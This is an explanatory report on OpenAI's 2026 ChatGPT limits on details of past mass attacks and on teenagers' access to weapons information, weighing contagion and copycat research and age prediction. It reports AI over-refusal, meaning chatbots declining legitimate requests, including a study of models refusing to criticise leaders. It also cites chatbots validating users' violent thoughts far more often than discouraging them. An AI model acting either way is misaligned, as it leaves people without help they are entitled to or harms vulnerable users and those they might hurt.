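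Her reply works better for some facts than for others. Reconstructing an attack from an inquiry report, a trial transcript and a dozen news stories takes hours, so a chatbot that does it in seconds saves an attacker real effort. It can also answer follow-up questions, which a newspaper archive can't. But withholding the kind of gun an attacker used makes almost no difference if the first paragraph of an encyclopaedia article names it.

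The same reasoning applies to the harmless users. A chatbot helps researchers and journalists most when the sources are long and scattered, which is also when it would help an attacker most. The historian can still read five inquiry reports herself, but it will take her longer. A reporter checking a false rumour about an attacker's weapon on the night of the attack may not have that time. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT would summarise an inquiry report that a user had uploaded. The user would already have every detail in it, but the summary might still count as a reconstruction.

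An incomplete answer can mislead people if ChatGPT doesn't tell them it has left something out. The 2025 training method gives some protection because it rewards open and well-explained refusals. If OpenAI applies that method to the limits for all users, the historian should at least learn that she needs to look elsewhere.

Civil liberties groups do not appear to have responded publicly to the limits in the weeks after the announcement. OpenAI said in April that civil liberties experts had helped guide its work on violence, but it didn't name them or describe their advice.

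Critics of chatbots also complain of *over-refusal*, which means declining legitimate requests because they resemble dangerous ones. Yuan and colleagues treat it as a real failure and note that it gets worse when developers push a model too hard towards harmlessness. Their results suggest that partial answers reduce the problem. They tested experimental models on 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some harmless lookalikes to catch over-refusal. The model trained on safe completions was as safe as the one trained to refuse and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

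The problem persisted in 2026, when ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) covered a study which found that major AI models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world. Criticising a politician is a very different request from reconstructing a massacre, so the study can't show how often ChatGPT refuses harmless questions about past attacks. The 2025 paper doesn't report a figure for those refusals either.

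Such a figure would have to separate refusals that follow OpenAI's policy from those that misapply it. ChatGPT follows the policy if it declines to tell the historian where five attackers got their guns, however harmless she is. Declining to tell the pupil how a town recovered, because the question mentions a shooting, would be a mistake. A test that marks answers against OpenAI's policy would count the pupil's case as over-refusal and the historian's as correct, although she might have got her answer under the April policy.

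## Does withholding details of past attacks prevent new ones?

No published study appears to have tested whether a chatbot can prevent attacks by withholding details of earlier ones. The evidence comes mostly from research on news coverage, and it supports some of the limits that apply to everyone much better than others.

The limits could rest on three claims: attacks cluster because news of one prompts another, attackers study and copy earlier attackers, and withholding detail lowers the risk. One of these can be true without the others. For example, attackers might copy their predecessors but easily find the details elsewhere when ChatGPT withholds them.

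### Do attacks come in clusters?

In 2019 a gunman killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, and a day later another killed nine in Dayton, Ohio. The shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde in May 2022 were less than two weeks apart. The Trace (2023), a newsroom that covers gun violence, reported no apparent direct link between any of these attacks. Random events also cluster, so researchers have to work out whether attacks cluster more than they would by chance.

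Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, used a *self-exciting* model, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. In words, the model is:

*expected killings today = background rate + n × (what remains today of each earlier killing's effect, added together)*

*n* is the average number of new killings that one killing prompts. The effect is strongest right after a killing and fades exponentially. The researchers let the background rate follow the long-run average, so that a slow rise over several years wouldn't look like contagion. They tested whether this model fit the dates significantly better than the background rate alone.

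Their main data set covered 232 mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013, each with at least four deaths. For the 176 that involved guns, they estimated that each killing prompted 0.30 new ones and that the effect lasted 13 days on average. If so, about half of the prompted killings would come within nine days and almost nine in ten within four weeks. Roughly three in ten of the killings would have been responses to an earlier one, but this estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.56, or from about one killing in eight to more than half. For 188 school shootings from a different list, they estimated 0.22 new shootings each and almost the same duration.

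Towers and colleagues suspected that national news spread the effect. Killings close together in time were not especially close geographically, a pattern one would expect if people were reacting to national coverage. The researchers also found no significant contagion among shootings with three or fewer deaths, and suggested that these are too common to cause a sensation.

That second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. Towers and colleagues' best estimate for the smaller shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for mass killings, but the interval was wide enough to include zero. They also didn't measure news coverage, and they acknowledge that they tested for a pattern in the timing, whatever its cause.

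### Why other researchers found no contagion

Lankford and Tomek, in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, studied the same 232 killings and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared the real clusters of killings with those in 500 randomly generated calendars (116,000 dates in all) and found no evidence of contagion over a two-week period. They also found none when they compared killings that had received different amounts of public attention.

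Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018) replied in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* that a two-week cut-off hides the pattern. Their model predicts extra killings in the first few days after an attack and a relative shortage after about a week, which nearly cancel out over 14 days. If the dates were random, about 69% of killings should fall within 14 days of the previous one. The contagion model predicts 71%, which matches the real figure, but 232 killings are too few to distinguish between the two predictions.

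When Towers and colleagues compared the gaps day by day, the contagion model fitted better, both for the original data and for 102 later killings, from 2014 to October 2017, that they hadn't used to build it. This is a good answer to the timing test, and the later data make it unlikely that the model fitted only a quirk of the first eight years. But the rival model assumed a constant rate of killings, so a model based on any other cause of clustering over a few days would also have fitted better. The reply is also mostly about timing and does little to explain why the killings that got more attention were not more contagious.

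Douglas King and Sheldon Jacobson examined 323 mass killings from January 2006 to October 2016, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Mass killings happen randomly, yet rate has remained steady, study finds*. They sorted the killings by method and by type, such as public or family killings. Within each group, the time since the last killing did not help predict when the next would happen. But when they combined all the killings, they saw some sign that one could lead to another.

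The smaller groups may just have made a weak effect harder to detect. But if people were imitating what they saw on the news, a public shooting should mainly prompt more public shootings, and King and Jacobson found no such link. Their finding that the overall rate held steady over the decade is less relevant, because the average rate can hold steady even if shootings are contagious.

The mixture of different kinds of mass killing is a problem for all three research teams. *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026) points out that many mass killings happen within families or during other crimes, and that public shootings get far more coverage. People can't imitate a killing they never heard about, so studies of public shootings alone should be a better test of whether news coverage leads to more killings, though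 they have fewer cases.

In one such study, Fox and colleagues (2021) tracked shootings and news coverage together and found that shootings increased coverage but that coverage had little detectable short-term effect on shootings. Hornberger, King and Jacobson (2025), in *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing*, also did not detect a prominent effect for public killings, although Diouane and Silver write that there was some evidence of a subtle one. By contrast, *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* reported a link between mass shootings and online media coverage that remained significant after adjusting for the order of the shootings. For each shooting, that analysis considered only the one immediately before it.

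Diouane and Silver asked whether an attacker's survival or death influences what happens to the next attacker. They analysed 200 public mass shootings from 1966 to 2024 and estimated that each attack whose perpetrator survived triggered 0.34 attacks in which the perpetrator died at the scene (interval 0.09 to 0.81), with the effect lasting about 20 days. Using only shootings since 2000, they estimated 0.23 attacks and a duration of about four days. They say they were not measuring whether attacks themselves are contagious, and such unstable estimates would be a poor basis for judging that anyway.

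A short-term effect may well exist, but the evidence for it is weakest for public attacks, which are probably the kind OpenAI has in mind. Even a proven two-week effect would give little support to a permanent rule. It would be a reason to limit answers for a few weeks after each attack, when the news would reach everyone regardless of ChatGPT's answers.

### How attackers use earlier attacks

The evidence that some attackers study and copy their predecessors is much stronger, because many of them said so. Adam Lankford and Jason Silva collected 205 documented cases of mass shooters influenced by earlier attackers, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals an alarming fact about copycat mass shooters*. They counted a case only if there was evidence of a clear connection, such as a reference in a manifesto or a finding by investigators.

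Nearly 80% of these copycats attacked more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years. So copying can be real even if attacks don't cluster, since a study that only measures increases over two weeks will miss almost all of it. The long gap also makes a limit on past attacks more reasonable than a limit on breaking news. Newspapers eventually stop covering an attack, but ChatGPT can discuss one from 1999 as readily as one from last month.

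Lankford and Silva also compared the copycats with randomly matched attackers, using a data set of 857 shooters worldwide. Copycats were nearly three times as likely to choose the same type of location as their role models. On average, they killed ten fewer people than their role models did. This could mean that attacks become less deadly when they are imitated, but the role models may simply have become famous because their attacks were unusually deadly.

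The Columbine school shooting of 1999 has had the most imitators. Mark Follman, who later investigated the Tumbler Ridge chats, and his colleague Becca Andrews counted at least 21 copycat shootings and 53 thwarted plots in the United States over 15 years. *Mass shootings and the copycat effect* identified 21 copycat attacks in nine other countries between 1999 and 2022, mostly in schools. These counts don't show how common copying is among attackers in general, because the researchers looked for attackers who left a record of their influences, and some leave none.

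What attackers take from earlier attacks matters for OpenAI's rule. In *Different Types of Role Model Influence and Fame Seeking Among Mass Killers*, Langman (2017) examined 32 cases in which the attackers had acknowledged a role model or a desire for fame. He concluded that most admired their role models, felt similar to them, shared their grievances or wanted the same recognition, but were not learning how to carry out an attack. They copied phrases, clothes and anniversaries.

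If most copycats want a hero, withholding details of the hero's weapons and equipment, as ChatGPT's rule does, will do little to discourage them. Among the exceptions was an attacker in Finland who bought his guns from the same dealer as an earlier school shooter, which is the kind of detail ChatGPT is now supposed to leave out. The attacker at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 had compiled a spreadsheet on 500 killers and added details of their firearms to Wikipedia. His case shows that attackers can be interested in such details, and how much a determined person can find in public sources without a chatbot.

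Langman also describes five teenagers who attacked within two months of a crime they had mentioned. They were 14 or 15 years old and hadn't done much research or planning, so limiting detailed answers would have kept little from them.

The limit on comparing how much harm attacks caused has better support. Lankford and Madfis (2018), in *Don’t Name Them, Don’t Show Them, but Report Everything Else*, quote attackers who wanted to set a record or had noticed that a higher death toll brings more attention. They also cite Lankford's earlier finding that fame-seeking attackers killed and wounded more than twice as many people, on average, as other active shooters. A ranked list of attacks is close to what these people were looking for. But this doesn't show that seeing such a list made any of them more dangerous, because people who already want to kill are also more likely to look for one.

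These limits apply at every age. Lankford found that fame-seeking attackers averaged 20.4 years old, compared with 34.5 for other attackers, so a rule for under-18s alone would miss many of the people most interested in notoriety.

### Why resemblance can mislead

In 2002 a Texas jury convicted Andrea Yates of murder for drowning her children. The prosecution's expert witness had testified that an episode of the television drama *Law & Order* with a similar plot aired shortly before the drownings, and the prosecution suggested that she had copied it. No such episode existed, and an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2005. *When severe violence becomes a script* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) uses the case to show how easily people accept a story about imitation.

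The main argument of Mohiyeddini's paper on mothers with psychosis who kill their children also applies to mass attacks. People already drawn to violence seek out stories about it, so a resemblance between two crimes doesn't prove that the first influenced the second. A dated change in someone's plans after they learned a specific detail would be better evidence. Chat logs could provide it, because they record each question and answer in order. OpenAI holds such records for the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who discussed earlier school shootings with ChatGPT on the day of her own.

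The paper also summarises work by the criminologist Ray Surette, who found that offenders take instructions from the media more often than motives, which on its own would favour withholding technical detail. But Surette also concluded that copycat crime is more common in theft and other crimes committed for gain, where instructions are useful, than in violence that expresses anger or despair. Potential offenders of the second kind usually lack motivation rather than instructions. This is consistent with Langman's finding that most attackers took inspiration rather than methods from their role models.

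### What reporting guidelines leave out

Researchers and victims' families have campaigned for years to change how journalists cover mass shootings. Lankford and Madfis propose that news organisations stop publishing attackers' names and pictures, except while police are searching for a suspect, but report everything else in as much detail as they like. They reason that many attackers want fame, and that an attacker's name and face are the details that matter least to the public.

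OpenAI's rule is close to the reverse. The table compares the proposal with the details that OpenAI listed, as Bot Mutiny reported them.

| Detail | Lankford and Madfis's proposal for the news | OpenAI's all-user limits |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's name and picture | Withhold | Not on OpenAI's list |
| Weapons, equipment and how the attacker got them | Report | Withhold |
| Reconstruction of the attack | Report | Withhold |
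| Detailed comparison of the harm done | Report | Withhold |
| Warning signs | Report | Provide |

Lankford and Madfis even cite the *National Post*'s coverage of a January 2016 school shooting in La Loche, Canada, as a model of good practice. The newspaper published a moment-by-moment account of the attack without naming or picturing the 17-year-old suspect.

Keeping attackers anonymous is meant to remove a reward, while leaving out weapons and equipment is meant to remove practical help and a model to imitate. A cautious publisher could do both. But Lankford and Madfis wanted most of the information that OpenAI's rule withholds to be published, so their proposal doesn't support withholding it. Without that information, they argue, researchers would know less about how to stop attacks, and friends and relatives might be slower to recognise someone who was planning one. Lankford again defended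 reporting details of an attacker's behaviour for that reason in an interview with The Journalist's Resource. OpenAI partly addresses this concern by letting ChatGPT discuss warning signs, although it may be hard to explain what people missed in a particular case without describing the preparations.

Other guidelines fall in between. The parents of a victim of the 2012 shooting in Aurora, Colorado, founded the "No Notoriety" campaign, which asks journalists to give victims more prominence than the killer. According to NPR's *Naming The Gunman Glorifies His Crimes* (2021), the broadcaster uses a killer's name sparingly and focuses on the victims.

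Some journalists object to withholding even the attacker's name. The journalism institute Poynter (2017) argued that teachers might not have come forward about their earlier concerns with the Virginia Tech attacker if the media hadn't named him. Withholding facts can also leave false reports uncorrected. Poynter recalled that reporters first blamed the Sandy Hook shooting on the attacker's brother, an error they fixed by naming the right person.

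None of this establishes that the guidelines prevent attacks. Lankford and Madfis show that media restraint is practical: television networks avoid showing fans who run onto the field, and many Finnish outlets refused to name the attacker after a school shooting in 2008. These examples don't show that restraint saves lives, and Lankford and Madfis say it may be impossible to forecast how many attackers anonymity would deter.

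### The parallel with suicide reporting

Research on suicide provides much better evidence that the content of a report can affect what people do. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect*, reviewed 108 papers and found that the vast majority pointed to a causal relationship between media reports and suicide rates. Non-fictional reports about celebrities had the biggest influence. Reports can also protect people, since those that describe someone coping with a crisis are associated with fewer suicides.

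A 2020 meta-analysis in the *BMJ* pooled studies of what happened after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. According to Mohiyeddini's summary, the number of suicides was about 13% higher in the month or two after such reports. Where the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose further.

The result for methods is the closest support for OpenAI's decision to withhold equipment and other practical details. It suggests that including a specific fact can influence behaviour more than the news alone would, even when the fact is simple and widely available. Many mass attackers are also suicidal. In Towers and colleagues' data, 46% of people who committed mass killings with guns died by suicide or provoked the police into killing them.

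The parallel has limits. A mass attack usually takes planning, a target and weapons, and Diouane and Silver suggest that the long delay between being inspired to attack and being able to may make attacks less prone to short-term contagion. The suicide findings also concern prominent coverage that reached many people, including those who weren't looking for it.

Mass attacks are also too rare for researchers to measure an effect of that size. Diouane and Silver's data include 200 public shootings over 58 years, or about 3.4 a year. If the all-user limits reduced that number by 13%, the United States would have roughly one fewer attack every two years, a difference that normal year-to-year variation would hide.

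### From news coverage to private answers

Research has not tested whether the effects of news coverage carry over to a chatbot's private answers. One of the closest studies, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), examined how chatbots replied when users expressed violent thoughts. The chatbots validated the users' feelings in 59.6% of cases and discouraged violence in only 16.7%. This is evidence that chatbots can respond badly to people at risk of hurting someone. It doesn't show whether information about past attacks made any of those people more dangerous, or whether withholding it would have helped.

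The limits could be less or more useful than the media research implies, because a chatbot's answer differs from a news report. News can give people an idea they weren't looking for. Someone who asks ChatGPT to reconstruct a massacre has already heard of it, so a shorter answer can't prevent that first exposure.

ChatGPT's answers are also private, so they give an attacker no public recognition. Lankford and Madfis argue that fame-seekers want their names and faces everywhere, and that mentions on social media or comment boards wouldn't satisfy them. If so, future attackers are unlikely to be deterred by knowing that ChatGPT will describe them only briefly. The limits might still make it harder for someone to feed an existing obsession with famous killers.

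On the other hand, a conversation with a chatbot can continue for months and adapt to the person's interests. Someone who identifies with an earlier attacker could ask about his life, equipment and mistakes, and then ask how their own situation compares. Studies of news coverage will underestimate the benefit of withholding details if a chatbot makes such an obsession easier to sustain, but overestimate it if people find the details on another website.

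## What do the rules for teenagers add?

If practical details about weapons or security systems could be misused, ChatGPT will give fewer of them to users OpenAI treats as under 18, even when the question looks harmless and nothing in their chats suggests violent intent. Most of OpenAI's earlier rules for teenagers are meant to protect the teenager using ChatGPT. The new limits mainly protect other people from that teenager, so they need a different justification.

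### What a teenager can still ask

ChatGPT should still answer questions about the history of gunpowder, the law on carrying knives or the arguments over gun control in full, because they aren't requests for practical information. Instructions for getting past a lock are clearly practical, but ChatGPT may well have refused many requests for them already. The new limits will probably matter most for questions in between, such as how to clean a rifle or how a metal detector works. The condition that the information "could be misused" may not narrow the limits much, because someone could misuse almost any practical fact about a weapon.

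OpenAI probably included security systems because an attacker may have to get into a locked building. In an announcement about preventing violence, the term more likely means alarms, cameras and locks than computer security. If it does cover computer security, the rule would also affect teenagers learning to protect a network.

It is also unclear how much practical information on these subjects ChatGPT will withhold from teenagers. Constantin writes that ChatGPT "will stop giving" them such information. Bot Mutiny, which follows OpenAI's text more closely, reports that the company is placing "further limits" on it, which could still allow some practical answers.

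OpenAI said it was "working to apply" some of these limits to users it predicts are under 18, so teenagers who gave their real age when they signed up might get them sooner than those whose age OpenAI has to estimate. Teenagers in either group may not have all of the limits on their accounts yet.

Teenagers can still use ChatGPT to prevent or calm violence, find support and reach an adult they trust. For example, if a pupil's classmate has talked about bringing a knife to school, ChatGPT should help the pupil decide whom to tell and what to say.

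A harder case is a 14-year-old who finds a gun at home and asks how to tell whether it is loaded. The question is practical and concerns a weapon, but the child may be trying to avoid an accident. ChatGPT could give useful advice without explaining how the gun works, by telling them to leave it alone, move away and fetch an adult.

### The under-18 rules before October

In December 2025 OpenAI added a set of Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The principles cover users aged 13 to 17 and rest on four commitments, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025):

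- Put teenagers' safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals.
- Encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help.
- Treat teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults.
- Be open with them about what to expect.

Fox News reported that, under the first commitment, ChatGPT should put protection ahead of a teenager's autonomy when a safety risk appears. The October limits go further because they apply even when no risk has appeared in the chat.

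Under the principles, ChatGPT should take extra care with teenagers on self-harm and suicide, romantic or sexual roleplay, explicit content, dangerous activities and substances, body image and eating disorders, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. In these conversations, it should offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to seek help offline. If the danger is immediate, it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

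OpenAI's summary of these areas does not mention weapons, though "dangerous activities" could include them. ChatGPT already had separate limits on helping teenagers find or obtain weapons before October. The new limits also cover information that a teenager could ask for without wanting a weapon.

The rules on roleplay, in which ChatGPT speaks as a character, are stricter than those on most other subjects. Fox News reported that the models must avoid immersive romantic roleplay and "first-person intimacy" with teenagers, which presumably includes ChatGPT telling a teenager that it loves them. The models must also avoid violent or sexual roleplay, even when it isn't graphic. A 15-year-old could probably still get help with a short story about a battle, but ChatGPT shouldn't play one of the soldiers and act out the battle with them.

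The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's principles, and its chief executive, Arthur Evans, encouraged developers to take "a more protective approach for younger users". The principles set one standard for ages 13 to 17, and reports of the October limits don't mention any difference within that range. If protection should decrease with age, a single set of rules will be too loose for the youngest teenagers or too tight for the oldest.

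The principles describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave, so they aren't evidence of what ChatGPT does. Their wording may also have changed. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec on 29 October 2026, the day before it announced the new limits, around five values that include harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent.

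### What ChatGPT for Teens changed

OpenAI packaged its under-18 rules as ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The company was then facing a series of lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). The teen version's extra safeguards cover mostly the same subjects as the principles, plus violence, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

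Many of the other changes concern schoolwork. In Study Mode, ChatGPT works through a problem with guiding questions and explanations instead of just giving the answer. Parents and teenagers can set "Study Hours" during which this mode is on by default. ChatGPT can also show a reminder about doing homework responsibly when a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut. OpenAI had already introduced more frequent break reminders for teenagers in July.

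Several of these rules could apply at once to a pupil writing an essay on gun violence. ChatGPT might ask questions instead of drafting a paragraph, leave out details of past attacks and shorten its explanation of how a weapon works. The pupil needs to know which of these is happening, because they can answer a guiding question by thinking harder but will have to look elsewhere for information that ChatGPT withholds. OpenAI's commitment to openness implies that ChatGPT should tell them which it is doing.

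### What parents can set and what they can't see

Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off voice mode, manage access to image generation and turn on Study Mode, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). They can also control whether ChatGPT remembers things about the teenager and whether OpenAI uses the teenager's chats to train its models, as OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* explains.

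None of these controls lets a parent read the teenager's conversations. OpenAI instead alerts parents to certain serious events, which it says keeps them informed while respecting teenagers' privacy. TechRepublic listed the limits on monitoring among the gaps that remained after the August launch.

The alerts originally covered signs of acute distress, such as possible self-harm. In July 2026 OpenAI added one for when it closes a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts of violence. Vidhya Ramalingam, the chief executive of Moonshot, the violence-prevention firm OpenAI consulted, said that notifying a parent "with a route to more context" was a critical first step. Without that context, a parent can't tell whether OpenAI closed the account over a bad joke or a threat against a classmate. OpenAI widened its alerts again in August and is working on one for when it pauses an account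 because a teenager has repeatedly discussed violence.

A teenager who only asks practical questions about rifles wouldn't set off either of these violence alerts. That spares hunting families many false alarms. But the parents of a teenager who was becoming obsessed with weapons might hear nothing until OpenAI paused or closed the account, by which point the problem could be serious.

Parents who never link their accounts won't get alerts, but the content limits still apply to their children. This fits OpenAI's stated view that responsibility for young people's safety should not fall mainly on them or their parents. OpenAI accepted in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) that developers should build in suitable safeguards by default. Those defaults probably most benefit teenagers whose parents take little notice of what they do online.

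### Why teenagers might need stricter limits

OpenAI says it bases its under-18 rules on child development research. It cites differences in how teenagers judge risk, control impulses, respond to peers and regulate emotions.

The point about impulses supports the weapons limits most directly. An angry 15-year-old who has to spend an evening searching for information might calm down before finding it, while the delay would matter little to someone who has planned an attack for months. But an impulsive attack may not require much information. The five young imitators Langman described, for example, had done little research or planning. The limits would help most with teenagers who act on impulse but lack a particular fact they need, and nobody seems to know how many there are.

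A better argument is that teenagers usually need this information less. An adult might own a gun legally, work as a locksmith or be choosing an alarm for a new house. Most 15-year-olds do none of these things, and many countries restrict the weapons they can buy or carry. The average teenager therefore loses less than the average adult when ChatGPT withholds the same answer. This would justify a stricter rule for teenagers even if they were no more likely than adults to misuse the information.

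The teen limits also don't depend on ChatGPT noticing that something is wrong. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI acknowledges that it is still working on how to recognise warning signs reliably. A rule that covers every teenager will also cover one who hides what they are planning. But the same reasoning would support restricting adults, so the main argument for treating the two groups differently is still what each group loses from being restricted.

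### What harmless teenagers lose

Some teenagers have a good reason to ask practical questions about weapons. A 16-year-old preparing for a hunting course might want to know how to carry a rifle safely over a fence, and a competitive shooter might ask why her shots keep landing low. A fuller answer to the hunter's question might prevent an accident.

These two should be able to ask an instructor or a coach, who would probably give better advice than a chatbot. A pupil writing a school essay can use a library or a search engine. Each of them usually loses little, but the rules affect many harmless teenagers for every dangerous one, and those with no knowledgeable adult to ask will lose more.

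OpenAI could reduce this loss by letting parents approve certain subjects, since a parent who takes a teenager hunting already knows why the teenager is asking about rifles. Accounts of the October announcement don't mention such an option. One drawback is that some parents would approve a subject without knowing that their child was in trouble. But a blanket limit is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's commitment not to talk down to teenagers, because a 17-year-old who competes in biathlon may know more about rifle safety than most adults who would get a full answer.

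The limits might also push teenagers towards tools with fewer safeguards. A teenager who gets an unhelpful answer can try another chatbot, borrow an adult's account or run a model on their own computer. They would then lose ChatGPT's other protections, including its rules on self-harm and any alerts to their parents. That could matter a great deal for a teenager who is thinking about hurting someone, because they have a stronger reason to switch and more need of the protections than a hunter with one question about a rifle.

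There appear to be no published figures on how many teenagers switch to other tools after a refusal. Most will probably not abandon a familiar product over one shortened answer, especially if ChatGPT still helps with their homework. They are more likely to switch if they run into limits often, which is a reason for OpenAI to interpret "practical information" narrowly.

Stricter rules for teenagers also affect everyone else's privacy, because OpenAI has to estimate users' ages to apply them. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* notes that people have used child safety to weaken privacy protections before, and questions OpenAI's suggestion that the two necessarily conflict. Limits that apply to all users avoid this privacy problem, because ChatGPT can enforce them without knowing anyone's age.

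### Should teenagers be using ChatGPT at all?

Axios predicted that the August launch would revive the debate over whether teenagers should use chatbots at all. OpenAI had already argued in its July post that keeping teenagers away from AI until adulthood would leave them less prepared to use an important technology. It compared doing so to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18.

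OpenAI supported this with its own data, reporting that in a given week, nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity. The figure shows that useful purposes are common, but these categories could cover almost anything except entertainment and companionship. A teenager who asks one homework question and then spends the week confiding in ChatGPT may count towards it. The figure also can't show whether teenagers learn more with ChatGPT than without it. OpenAI also mentions promising early results for tools like Study Mode, which are more relevant evidence.

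The comparison with the internet is partly fair, because teenagers will encounter AI at school and at work whatever OpenAI does. But unlike a search engine, a chatbot can hold a conversation for months or tell a lonely user that it understands them. The comparison is also strongest as an argument against a total ban, while many critics object instead to the quality of the protections. TechRepublic warned six days after the launch that the new protections were "not a guarantee".

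The most serious public criticism came in October from Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families. After testing ChatGPT for Teens, it called the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI had named the group in July as one of the organisations it works with to share good practice, so its verdict is harder to dismiss as that of a habitual opponent.

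The APA takes a position between the two. In the statement OpenAI published, Evans said young people *might* benefit from AI if they balance it with the human contact they need for their development. He also wanted trusted adults to supervise their use thoroughly and discuss it with them. Parental controls can help with supervision, but a parent who can't read the chats still depends largely on the teenager to bring them up.

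## How does ChatGPT decide that a user is under 18?

ChatGPT starts with the age a person gives when they create an account. OpenAI then uses a program to estimate, from how they use the account, whether they are under 18. If the estimate points to a teenager, ChatGPT can switch the account to the under-18 experience, even if its owner gave their age as 35. The teen limits on weapons information follow this estimate, so they also apply to some adults whom the program mistakes for teenagers. The limits on information about past mass attacks apply to everyone, regardless of age.

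### From sign-up to the teen version

A 15-year-old who enters her real date of birth goes straight into the under-18 experience. Age prediction is meant to identify minors who claim to be adults. In January 2026, OpenAI said its model combines several signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page current in November 2026, also lists the general topics the user talks about.

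None of these signals is strong evidence of age on its own. Someone who asks about algebra homework at five every weekday afternoon may be a pupil, a parent helping one, or a teacher preparing a lesson. A combination is more informative, because a teacher would probably also ask about adult matters such as a mortgage. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much weight each signal gets, and the weights may have changed, since it said in January that it was using the rollout to learn which signals improve accuracy.

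ChatGPT's age prediction produces a probability. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* points out that judging someone likely to be an adult is different from knowing they are one.

When a new age estimate moves someone from the adult version to the teen version, their account stays open. OpenAI emails them and shows a prompt in ChatGPT inviting them to verify their age. Users can also check their age category in their account settings. Adults who get a vague answer about a rifle may want to do this, because they can't tell from the answer alone whether OpenAI has classed them as a teenager or whether any adult would have got the same reply.

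OpenAI announced this system in *Building towards age prediction* on 16 September 2025, while still developing it. It began rolling the system out on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026 and expected to extend it to the European Union within weeks. By November, OpenAI's help page had special instructions for Italy, so the system had reached at least part of the EU.

On 7 October OpenAI updated its help page. *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, presented automatic detection as new, although it was almost nine months old. Constantin reported that on 30 October OpenAI announced a stronger version, which keeps checking new signals and moves users when their age estimates change. An adult whom ChatGPT treated as an adult in March could therefore be in the teen version in November. An account can also move back if ChatGPT later determines that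 its owner is 18 or older.

### The way out through Persona

Adults who want to leave the teen version send Persona a live selfie, a photo of a government ID, or both, depending on the country. If someone provides both, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the selfie with the picture on the ID. People can cover the ID number before uploading the photo, but their name, date of birth and picture must be visible.

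OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days of the check, and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or "an age prediction". That phrase suggests that the selfie check also estimates age, using a person's face instead of their habits. If so, a young-looking 19-year-old might fail it and have to show an ID.

In January OpenAI promised misclassified adults a "fast, simple" way to restore full access with a selfie. But in November verification wasn't available to every account, and a fault in the mobile apps was showing the option to people who couldn't use it. OpenAI says adults can verify at any time if a new estimate has moved them out of the adult version.

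Adults can also stay in the teen version and keep using ChatGPT without verifying their age. But OpenAI mentions separate notices that require some users to verify their age, sometimes by a deadline. It doesn't explain on the help page who gets them.

Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on their account. Some adults might prefer to prove their age once than to have a program keep analysing their habits, but the age settings don't show the verification option to people ChatGPT already classes as adults. They may have to wait until the system gets their age wrong before they can opt out this way, although they can also email OpenAI to object to how it uses data for age prediction.

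### What happens when OpenAI is unsure

OpenAI says it uses the under-18 experience when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. It announced this rule in September 2025 and repeated it at the January rollout.

One argument for the rule is that OpenAI is more likely to hear about and fix a wrong guess when the user is an adult. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version has a reason to complain and a way to prove their age, but a 14-year-old placed in the adult version may be happy with it and has no reason to tell anyone.

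OpenAI hasn't said how confident it needs to be, but it can't be applying the rule literally to everyone. It knows almost nothing about a new account except the age the user entered, so a strict default would put every new user in the teen version until they had built up a history or verified their age. When testers from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute created accounts with a stated age of 19, those accounts started in the adult version without any verification.

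OpenAI's Teen Safety Blueprint, a policy document from 2025, extends the under-18 default to people who use ChatGPT without logging in. It is unclear whether ChatGPT does this today, because the current help page covers only accounts. It is also harder to tell whether a logged-out user is under 18, since most of the signals the page lists, such as the age of the account, don't exist without an account.

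Without those signals, OpenAI would have little choice but to treat all logged-out visitors alike. If it follows the Blueprint, the teen limits will apply to adults until they log in; otherwise, teenagers can escape the limits by logging out.

### Why many of the "teenagers" could be adults

A system can classify most users correctly and still put a large number of adults in the teen version, because ChatGPT has many more adult users than users under 18. This is known as the *base-rate problem*.

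Take an invented example with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 10% belong to minors. The system correctly identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults:

- Of the 100,000 minors, it places 90,000 in the under-18 experience and misses 10,000.
- Of the 900,000 adults, it places 45,000 in the under-18 experience.

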